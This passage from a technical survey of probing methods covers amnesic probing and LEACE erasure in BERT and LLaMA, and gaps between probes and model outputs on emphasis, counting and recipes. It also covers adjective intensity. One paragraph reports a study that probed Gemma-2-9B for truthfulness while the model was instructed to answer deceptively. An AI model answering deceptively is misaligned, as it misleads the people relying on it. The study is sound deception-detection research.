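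| Word | True label | Original state | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ugly | weaker | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 1.0) | (0, 0) |
| hideous | stronger | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.0) | (0, 0) |
| intelligent | weaker | (1.0, 1.0) | (0.6, 1.2) | (0, 0) |
| brilliant | stronger | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

For "hideous", h · w is 2.5 and w · w is 5, so round 1 subtracts half of w and moves the word to exactly the same point as "ugly". The old probe now labels all four words "weaker". But the words still lie on a line, with "brilliant" at one end and "intelligent" at the other. A new probe that cuts the line just after "brilliant" gets three of the four right, as many as the old probe did. Round 2 removes the direction of the line, which removes strength along with everything else about the words.

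A real hidden state has hundreds of directions, so losing a few matters little. But INLP removes many directions when there are many labels, because the probe has a set of weights for each label and every round removes the directions that all of those sets define.

### BERT's predictions without grammar

Elazar and colleagues edited BERT's final hidden states, just before the output layer turns them into word predictions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it started out 94% correct. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The results, in percent except for the number of directions:

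| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
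| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. By this measure, BERT's predictions depended on parts of speech and named entities but not on phrase boundaries, even though a probe could identify those boundaries well above chance.

A second control gave the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained the output layer. If accuracy had dropped only because the labels were missing, it should recover. It rose to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, though the retraining itself adds a few points. For dependency labels it reached only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information as well.

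Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (absolute rank correlation 0.09, p = 0.87). But six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and without dependency labels the correlation would be 0.6. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a single property that probes can decode but the output layer doesn't use is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode.

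In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT also made the kind of mistake expected of a model without part-of-speech information, predicting "rotate" or "say" where it had previously predicted "and" or "of".

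Elazar and colleagues also edited earlier layers. When BERT could see the word, removing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by about 41 points, even though probes could read them from every layer with more than 80% accuracy. This counts against using probes' success at early layers to argue that BERT processes parts of speech there.

### Removal that takes too much

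BERT's hidden state has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves the model very little to use. The random control is meant to account for this, but it becomes unreliable when so little is left. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties they tested. For fine parts of speech, BERT got 14.6% of words right after INLP and 4.9% after random removal, so the original finding for that property did not replicate with the original tool.

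Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that a probe will often use features that merely correlate with the property it is trained to detect. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy, because the correlated features let the probe separate the hardest examples by a wider margin. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated features too.

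Their illustration uses hidden states with one number for a person's profession and one for gender. Suppose the two correlate in the training data, so a gender probe learns the weights (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). Two people with the same profession have hidden states (1, 3) and (1, −3). Removing the probe's direction changes these to (−1, 1) and (2, −2). A classifier that uses only the sign of the profession number assigned both people the same profession before the removal, but assigns them different ones afterward.

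Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a given concept. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words like "never", so removing negation should not have affected its accuracy. But INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction correlated in the data used for the removal. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. A random-direction control does little to prevent this error, because features that correlate with the task will usually matter more than random ones.

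### Erasing the difference between averages

Later methods avoid most of this unintended loss of information by using class averages instead of training a series of probes. In the adjective example, the two weaker words average (0.75, 1.0) and the two stronger ones (1.25, 0.5), a difference of (0.5, −0.5). Removing that direction moves "ugly" and "brilliant" to (0.75, 0.75), and "hideous" and "intelligent" to (1, 1). Each point now has one weaker and one stronger word, so no probe can tell the labels apart, but one of the two dimensions remains.

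*LEACE* (2023) proves that this works in general for linear probes: they can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. If the averages are equal, a linear probe's average score is the same for every class, and any variation around that average only adds to its loss. The paper then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

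r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all hidden states. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the correlated part. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE cut the number of independent directions by 17, while INLP cut it by 360 and still left some of the information.

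Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP, LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method that also uses class averages. Each cell gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after targeted removal, then the percentage after random removal of the same size. Before removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
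|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

These results come from a single run, but they clearly show that BERT depends on all three properties, or on something close to them, though much less than INLP suggested. Removing fine-grained parts of speech caused a drop of 82 points in the original study, compared with 23 with LEACE.

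The small edits also make it possible to erase a property at every layer of a larger model. When *LEACE* erased part of speech this way in Meta's LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

LEACE does not solve the problem of correlated features. It makes the two classes' averages equal, so if stronger adjectives are also rarer on average, it removes that difference in rarity too. Newer erasers are designed to protect selected information. For example, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses, preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the labels of the main task.

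### Removal that takes too little

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing where the right result was known in advance. Its inference problems replace a phrase in a sentence with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "She saw a dog" entails "She saw an animal", but "She didn't see a dog" does not entail "She didn't see an animal". Whether the first sentence entails the second depends on just two features: how the phrases relate and whether the context reverses the direction of entailment. Removing either feature, or both, usually made little difference to accuracy.

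They then removed the correct answer itself. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after, with each model's training data in brackets.

| Model | Probe for the answer | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (MNLI, HELP) | 78.1 → 40.6 | 79.8 → 78.2 |
| RoBERTa (double fine-tuning) | 82.8 → 57.9 | 80.2 → 63.7 |
| RoBERTa (MNLI) | 73.6 → 58.3 | 57.4 → 57.5 |
| BERT (SNLI, HELP) | 47.1 → 47.4 | 45.9 → 45.9 |
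| BERT (SNLI) | 42.4 → 42.2 | 49.4 → 49.4 |

Four of the five models answered almost exactly as before. For the two BERT models, this doesn't show whether they use the property, because the probe's accuracy did not change either. The result for the RoBERTa model in the top row is harder to explain, because the probe's accuracy fell by 37 points and the model's by less than two, yet a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly must carry information about the answer.

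Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions and that the hidden states hold the same information many times over. Keeping as few as three random directions was sometimes enough for full accuracy. But copies that a linear probe can read should have kept the probe's accuracy high too, so redundancy alone doesn't explain the top row. Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that the probes found. Accuracy rose much faster as more of the answer's directions were kept than as more random ones were.

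The danger is greatest when researchers remove only one direction, as they often do. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after each such removal, on small models that tracked brackets or determined whether a string had an odd number of ones. The new probe recovered the old accuracy in every case checked. On the odd-or-even task, removing one direction from a pretrained model reduced its accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the full set of directions that INLP found eliminated almost all of it.

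An edit can also be too weak to test anything. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) removed a probe's direction from a model that tended to choose options by their names instead of their descriptions, and the tendency didn't change. The edit had moved the model's scores less than a random edit did, so the paper draws no conclusion from the result.

Even perfect linear erasure can leave non-linear traces. Suppose that every weaker adjective sits at 0 on some direction, while half of the stronger ones sit at −1 and half at +1. Both classes average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but anything that measures distance from 0 can separate them. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they could do this. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can erase such traces without damaging the rest of the representation.

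### When the probe's labels follow the model's answers

Removal can also show that a probe and a model rely on different parts of the same hidden state. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a probe for whether a statement is true with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the hidden states into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both lists.

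Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Part of this gap comes from the selection method, since the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Nearly all the flips they examined went from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct, so the features seem to push the model towards an answer rather than help it judge the statement.

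Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, warn about a similar confusion in probes that learn to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Such a probe may detect only which answer the model gives, even if it seems to detect good reasoning. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on questions such as whether "Alice is married to Bob" entails or contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time, getting almost all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Separating right answers from wrong ones therefore amounted to separating the two types of question, which a probe could do without detecting any reasoning.

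To test the same contrast causally, Yuan and Vlachos took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it to a late layer, a method called steering. When they steered only on contradictions, the model got all of them right. They then steered on 500 entailment questions that the model already handled well, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. On three other reasoning tests, steering gave exactly the same accuracy as adding a constant to the score of one answer.

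The paper also claims that steering at any strength causes this damage, but its own results contradict that, since weaker steering reaches 100% on the original mix of questions. Its evidence about timing is more convincing. Steering only at the final answer token fixed every contradiction, while steering only during the written reasoning fixed none, so the direction changed the answer without improving the reasoning that led to it.

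### What a removal result licenses

Suppose a researcher erases adjective strength from BERT's hidden states by removing certain directions, then looks at the model's predictions for the gap in "The soup is warm, in fact it's ___". If "hot" becomes less likely, and removing the same number of random directions doesn't have this effect, she can conclude that the prediction depends on something in the erased directions. To conclude that it depends on strength, she also has to rule out properties that correlate with strength, for instance by erasing word frequency separately, and show that unrelated predictions remain intact.

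*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns these requirements into scores. Completeness C measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target property, and selectivity S measures how well it preserves other properties. This selectivity is different from the selectivity of control tasks. The harmonic mean of C and S, 2CS / (C + S), measures the edit's reliability, so an edit that does nothing has a reliability of zero despite its perfect selectivity.

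If "hot" stays just as likely, the researcher should first train new probes, including non-linear ones, on the edited hidden states. If any of them can still predict strength, she can't tell from the null result whether BERT uses it. If none can, she has some evidence that the layers after the edit don't need strength for this prediction.

Even then, BERT may have used strength before the edit. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries, whose removal made no difference at the last layer but a small one in the middle of the network. Later layers may also recompute the property from the surrounding words. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy, ending only 6 to 13 points lower. A null result from one layer therefore applies to the whole model only if no earlier layer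 has used the property and it stays undecodable in every later layer.

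## When the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong

Some studies compare a probe's answers with the model's own. When the probe is right on inputs that the model gets wrong, researchers often conclude that the model knows the answer but fails to express it.

### Emphasis in speech

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses English audiobooks in which software scored every word for emphasis from its pitch, loudness and duration. Two cut-offs divide the scores into three classes: not prominent (48.0% of the test words), prominent (27.3%) and very prominent (24.7%).

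One of the models they tested was Qwen2-Audio, in which an audio encoder turns a recording into vectors for a language model. They averaged the language model's hidden states over the stretch of audio for each word and trained a linear probe on about 570,000 labelled words. They also gave the model the recording with a numbered list of its words and asked it to label each one. A second model, Qwen3.8 27B, had only the text. The results on readers whom the probes had not heard in training:

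| Model | Method | Words correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always guessing "not prominent" | 48.0 |
| None | Giving each word its most common label | 62.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Linear probe | 74.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Prompt with the recording | 39.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Prompt without the recording | 43.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Linear probe on starting vectors | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
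| Qwen3.8 27B | Prompt with no examples | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Prompt with 500 examples | 62.0 |

Qwen2-Audio has by far the larger gap, but it is the weaker evidence. The probe used the base version of the model, while the prompts went to a version with extra training in following instructions. That version could hardly do the task. When it could answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly repeated the numbered words without labels, and it called 93 of the 94 words it did label "not prominent". It would therefore have scored badly whatever information it had about prominence.

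The probe's success is also unsurprising. The software computed the labels from the recording, so a probe can predict them from any hidden states that preserve the sound well enough. Word timings alone give 65.0%. The probe did best on the third of the language model's 32 layers, so its input was close to the encoder's output.

The comparison is fairer for Qwen3.8, because the same model was both probed and prompted. The 3.8-point gap between the linear probes on its hidden states and on its starting vectors comes from context, which the starting vectors lack. A more powerful neural probe would have obscured this, because it scored 67.8% on Qwen3.8's hidden states and 66.6% on random vectors, one for each word.

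Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then looked at 948 words that readers emphasise in some sentences but not in others. For each word, they measured how well each method separated emphasised occurrences from the rest, with 0.5 being chance. The probe scored 0.69, the model's answers after 500 examples scored 0.63, and the probe on starting vectors scored 0.52. The model's answers therefore reflect much, but not all, of what the probe finds about context.

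They tried to close the rest of the gap. Adjusting the model's probabilities with 500 labelled utterances, which would correct misplaced cut-offs between the classes, raised its accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Asking the model which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't help either. They favour the explanation that the labels describe one person's reading, while the model describes a plausible one. Two people reading the same text get the same label on only 63.8% of words. If this explanation is right, the gap remains because the labels and the model's answers describe slightly different things, not because the model is hiding what it knows.

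### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time.

Linear probes did much better. Datta and colleagues trained one for each letter and tested it on new words to rule out memorisation. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on where the probe read:

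| Position | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single tokens, early layers | above 90% |
| Last token of the word | above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | below 80% |

The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information has become harder to read by then. Datta and colleagues report that they could still decode the correct count from earlier layers when the model's answer was wrong.

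Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see what the model would predict at that point. In the last layers, probability shifted from the correct count towards the model's usual answer. They call this suppression. But a model that always answers "1" has to raise the probability of "1" somewhere, and doing so late does not show that the earlier layers had settled on the right count. Testing on new words also does not rule out other shortcuts. For instance, longer words contain more of most letters, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting a word's length.

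This problem is worse in a study of repeated words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list with "apple" repeated ten times, and the model counted eight. Linear probes predicted the true count almost perfectly from every layer above the starting vectors. But the probes were trained on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repetitions, so a probe that tracked only prompt length would have done just as well. Venkatesh argues that one block near the end of the network causes the error by overwriting the correct count. Switching that block off did change the wrong answer, but the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number just before the block, not the correct 10.

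### A self-report that beats the probe

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found the opposite pattern. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. He then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out.

The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always guessing "left out" gives 65.0%, so this looks like a large effect. But the ingredients differ a lot, and a predictor that makes the best fixed guess for each one does much better:

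| Ingredient | Recipes that leave it out (%) | Best fixed guess | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic | 19 | included | 81 |
| Butter | 73 | left out | 73 |
| Heavy cream | 94 | left out | 94 |
| Soy sauce | 72 | left out | 72 |
| Sugar | 67 | left out | 67 |
| Average | 65 | | 77.4 |

The probe's advantage shrank from 18.8 points to 6.4. At layer 8, the linear and neural probes both scored 77.4%, while the linear probe on the final layer scored 68.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar. As Agarwal points out, the probes may have been detecting the type of dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe has no soy sauce whether or not anyone has banned it.

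The model's answers about what it would use were more accurate than any probe. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time. But when he asked the trained models to list what they would avoid, they named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five banned ingredients. If he had asked only for the list, a probe could have seemed to reveal knowledge that the model couldn't express, even though the model could express it when asked a different question.

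Agarwal reports that more than 90% of the trained models' recipes contained none of the five ingredients. But garlic, one of the five, appears in 81% of the recipes that supplied the probe's labels, so at most 19% of those could be free of all five. The probes may therefore have been run on a model that had not learned the constraint, though the lesson about baselines holds either way.

### From "decodable" to "known but not expressed"

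The argument behind many of these studies can be written out as follows:

1. On inputs that the model gets wrong, a probe predicts the right answer better than a suitable baseline.
2. It does so by reading information about the answer, and not just something that correlates with it.
3. The part of the model that produced the answer could have read this information too.
4. The model's output does not reflect it.
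5. So the model knew the answer and failed to express it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument briefly. It trains a probe on the final layer in cases where the model chose the wrong value. The probe finds the right value 73.9% of the time, which the paper cites as support for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used".

A suitable baseline is harder to find when a study looks only at errors. If a model always answers "1" and the true counts are 1, 2 and 3, the true count is 2 or 3 whenever the model is wrong. Someone who guesses between those two will be right half the time rather than a third. The recipe study shows how much a better baseline can change the result, and how a correlate such as the type of dish can stand in for the property of interest.

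Even if the first four statements are true, the last one follows only if having readable information about an answer amounts to knowing it. An audiobook recording contains everything needed to work out which words the reader emphasised, but nobody would say the recording knows which ones they are. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't make that assumption about knowledge. They use "represented" to mean only that a linear classifier with labelled data can recover the information, and they add that this doesn't imply the model has a concept of emphasis.

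### The output layer is linear too

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) defend the third statement well in *RepProbe*, a study of models that watch videos and count how often an action repeats. The clips show between 1 and 20 repetitions. Some come from exercise videos, and others are four-second animations of, for example, a flashing disc. The linear probe reads h, the last hidden state before the output layer, and scores each possible count using weights learned from 1,000 labelled clips. The output layer rescales h and then scores every token in the same way, and the token with the highest score is the most probable output. Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that because both are linear, the probe has no more capacity than the output layer, and any count it recovers was available to the model in a form the output layer could read.

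The table gives the average error in repetitions, on sets with equally many clips for each count:

| Clips | Model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, all counts | Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise, all counts | Qwen3-VL | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Exercise, 1–6 | Cosmos-Reason2 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
| Exercise, 1–6 | Qwen3-VL | 2.45 | 2.27 |
| Animated, all counts | Cosmos-Reason2 | 7.75 | 0.62 |
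| Animated, all counts | Qwen3-VL | 7.77 | 0.59 |
| Animated, 1–6 | Cosmos-Reason2 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| Animated, 1–6 | Qwen3-VL | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The controls are good. A probe trained on shuffled labels had an average error of 6.57, and the length of an exercise clip predicted the count much less accurately than the probe did. All the animations have the same length, so the probe couldn't have relied on length for those.

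The defence answers the worry that the probe performed a complicated calculation that the model could not. But the probe's weights were fitted to these counts, while pretraining set the output layer's weights to predict every kind of text. The experiment therefore shows that some linear layer could read the count from h, but not that the model's own output layer could.

The probe also learns from the labels that counts run from 1 to 20 and that all are equally common. Someone who knew this and answered "10" every time would have an average error of 5.0, well below Qwen3-VL's 7.88 on the exercise clips. So someone could achieve more than half of the probe's apparent advantage on these clips without looking at the video.

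Another problem with the animations is that, at their usual settings, both models receive only about 16 frames of a four-second clip. With 20 flashes, that is less than one frame per flash, so the frames cannot show each flash beginning and ending. A low answer may then reasonably describe what the model received, and the probe may have learned from its labels which pattern of frames goes with which count. The animations with 1 to 6 repetitions are better evidence because the models receive at least two frames per repetition, and the probe is still clearly more accurate there. Cosmos-Reason2 also received more frames of the exercise clips, a median of 57, and its probe was much more accurate at high counts.

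### Wrong answers from informative scores

A model's output can contain the right information even when its answer is wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) demonstrates this with a small example. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state R equals Z. The model gives labels 0 and 1 the scores S = (0, Z − 2) and chooses the label with the higher score.

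| Z | Hidden state | Scores for 0 and 1 | Model's choice | Probability of "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | 0, correct | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 0, wrong | 0.27 |

The model always chooses 0 and is right half the time, while a probe on the hidden state is always right. The correct label can still be recovered from the model's output scores, because the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every error. A probe's accuracy on the model's errors alone is weak evidence that it reads Z from the hidden state. Z is 1 in every error here, so a probe that always answered 1 would get all of them right.

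To find out whether the output layer loses information, a researcher has to compare the hidden state with the scores, not with the final choice. By the data-processing inequality, the step from state to scores can only lose information about Z. The amount lost is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

In the example, both terms on the right are zero.

The same distinction matters for implicature. GPT-4 tends not to draw implicatures, but it could still give "yes" a higher probability for warm/hot than for ugly/hideous.

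Ravulapalli and Chadha tried the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with saved versions from throughout its training. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, and the model had to give the task for one of the names. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the scores of the 25 possible tasks. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the two decoders did about equally well. The loss was 0.007 lower for the decoder trained on the scores, and the interval for the difference comfortably included zero. This gives no sign that the output layer lost information, but it isn't strong evidence that none was lost, because both decoders performed close to chance. They named the right task only 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, and picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random gives 16.7%.

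### What the labels give the probe

Unlike the model, which has only its prompt, a probe is trained on thousands of correct answers. In the emphasis study, the probe learns from the labels that "prominent" means pitch, loudness and length in a recording, where the cut-offs lie, and which words readers usually emphasise. The model has to guess this from a short instruction or infer it from examples.

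Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that the probe is a measuring instrument. Training it doesn't change the model, so the probe's labels don't help the model. Giving the probe fewer labels would only make the measurement less precise.

This argument is right about what the hidden states contain. The probe scores 62.9% on the starting vectors and 66.7% on a later layer, and since it was trained on the same labels both times, the difference reflects the vectors. The argument is less convincing for the difference between the probe's 66.7% and the prompted model's 62.0%, because only the probe was trained to predict these particular labels. Adjusting the model's probabilities gives its answers some of the same help, but the adjustment uses only three numbers per word. It can correct a bias towards one class, but it can't draw on a feature elsewhere in the hidden state that happens to match the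 labels better.

### Lost, unused or misreported

A model can give a wrong answer in at least three ways. The information may be lost before the model produces an answer. It may remain in the hidden states but have too little influence on the output. Or it may be reflected in the model's scores but not in its answer, because the model is biased towards one option or misinterprets the question.

To find where a model loses information, researchers can train probes at successive stages of the model. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) did this for four audio models, using recordings in which people spoke the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. In three models, the audio encoder passed on both kinds of information. In the fourth, Phi-4, emotion was no easier to decode from the encoder than from an untrained one on one set of recordings, so the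 later layers received little information about emotion. But a failed probe doesn't prove that information is gone. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which adding vectors changed a model's output in 5 of 72 cases where three decoding methods had all failed to find the answer.

When a model misreports, a researcher can examine its output more closely by training a decoder on the scores, adjusting the probabilities or asking the question differently. DeSTA2.5, one of Peng and Nuchged's models, answered "statement" for every recording, although a probe on its hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly. When they added a description of the speaker's tone to the prompt, the model no longer answered "statement" every time. It could therefore understand the question and give the other answer, an ability Qwen2-Audio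 never showed in the emphasis study.

To test whether the model could use the information, Peng and Nuchged replaced the hidden state with one from a recording in the opposite tone. The answer always shifted in the expected direction on the emotional recordings they tested. They also added the average difference between angry and neutral speech to Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states, which raised the share of angry recordings it recognised from 36.6% to 100%. But strong edits also made it call some neutral recordings angry. As in Yuan and Vlachos's steering experiments, the edit pushed the model towards one answer without making it better at telling the two apart.

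Stronger evidence would be an edit that corrects errors, leaves correct answers unchanged and doesn't require the researcher to supply the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha came close to this. They used a probe to choose the target and edited Pythia-1.4B's hidden state only when the probe's answer differed from the model's. In the fully trained model, accuracy on all prompts rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. Early in training, it fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

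When they set the target to the correct answer themselves, the edit at that early stage fixed 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. An edit can evidently give a model the right answer even where the probe could not find it, so fixing errors this way doesn't show that the model already had the answer.

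## Adjective intensity in BERT and the confound of word frequency

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, tested whether BERT's hidden states show which of two adjectives is stronger. Their measurements ranked many adjectives correctly by intensity. But stronger adjectives also tend to be rarer, so a measurement that detected only word frequency would often produce the same ranking.

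### Three datasets and a shared set of sentences

The study used three collections of adjectives that people had ranked by strength. Each consists of half-scales, so "good" never competes with "bad".

| Dataset | Half-scales | Pairs | Source of the adjectives | Half-scales with ties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo (2013) | 87 | 548 | WordNet, a database of word meanings | 44% | soft, quiet, inaudible, silent |
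| Wilkinson (2016) | 21 | 61 | Suggestions from crowd workers | 0% | damp, moist, wet |
| Crowd (2018) | 79 | 330 | A database of paraphrases | 30% | fine, remarkable, spectacular |

Two adjectives, such as "scary" and "frightening", tie when the annotators considered them equally strong. Measurements on hidden states give continuous numbers that are hardly ever equal, so they get almost every tied pair wrong.

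Because an adjective's hidden state also depends on the sentence around it, Garí Soler and Apidianaki put all the adjectives of a scale into the same sentences. From "I believe that war is immoral", for example, they made versions with "wrong", "sinful" and "evil". They started with 1,000 web sentences per adjective and kept ten per scale, choosing those where a separate model scored all the adjectives as fitting about equally well. The selection method was weak. In a test on 500 pairs of sentences, it picked the better sentence 59% of the time, compared with 51% for always picking the first. They then ran the sentences through the 12-layer BERT and recorded the adjectives' hidden states at every layer.

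### Ranking by similarity to the strongest word

The first method ranks adjectives by their similarity to the strongest adjective on the same scale. To rank "pretty" and "beautiful", it compares each word's hidden state with that of "gorgeous" using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The adjective with the higher similarity counts as the stronger one.

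Garí Soler and Apidianaki compared this with two baselines that don't use BERT. One ranks rarer words as stronger, and the other ranks words with fewer dictionary senses as stronger. The mildest word is in fact more frequent than the strongest on 75% of the scales, and it has more senses on 67%. Milder words are more frequent partly because people have more occasions to use them, since everything gorgeous is also pretty but not the reverse.

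The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly:

| Dataset | Similarity in BERT | Frequency | Number of senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.493 |
| Crowd | 0.646 | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| Wilkinson | 0.913 | 0.739 | 0.739 |

BERT's lead over frequency is small on the two larger datasets, at most 11 pairs on DeMelo. Its larger lead on Wilkinson comes from only 23 pairs, the number left after the reference words are removed. BERT orders 21 of them correctly and frequency 17. On Crowd, both baselines have a higher average rank correlation with the human order than BERT does (0.499 for frequency and 0.537 for senses, against 0.494). The comparison also favors BERT, because its scores come from whichever layer did best on each dataset. This method therefore provides little evidence that BERT encodes strength in addition to frequency.

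Cosine similarity may itself make the ranking depend on word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that similarities between BERT's hidden states are lower for frequent words, even when people judge the words equally similar. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) reports the same drop for the version of BERT in the adjective study. Since milder adjectives are usually more frequent, this effect alone would push them away from the strongest word and towards their correct place in the ranking. The effect is modest, as frequency alone explained about 6% of the variation in similarity when Zhou and colleagues compared different words. But adjectives on the same scale have similar meanings, so small differences may decide their order.

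### The intensity direction

The second method doesn't need a reference word. Subtracting the hidden state of "pretty" from that of "gorgeous" should cancel what the words share, which is the idea of beauty, and leave the difference in strength. Garí Soler and Apidianaki did this for the strongest and mildest word of every scale in a dataset and averaged the results:

d = the average over scales of (h_strongest − h_mildest)

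They then ranked new adjectives by the cosine similarity of their hidden states to d, the intensity direction. They built d from one dataset, leaving out any scale whose strongest or mildest word also appeared in the dataset used for testing. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, later used a variant that puts a scale's adjectives side by side in one input.

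The next table compares BERT with the baselines and with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. The last column shows results for a 2018 system that combined phrase patterns, a sentiment dictionary and paraphrases. The baseline scores differ from those above because the test now includes the strongest words.

| Tested on | Direction from | BERT | word2vec | Frequency | Senses | 2018 system |
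|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | Crowd | 0.646 | 0.633 | 0.575 | 0.493 | 0.653 |
| DeMelo | Wilkinson | 0.584 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.493 | 0.653 |
| Crowd | DeMelo | 0.739 | 0.657 | 0.606 | 0.658 | 0.639 |
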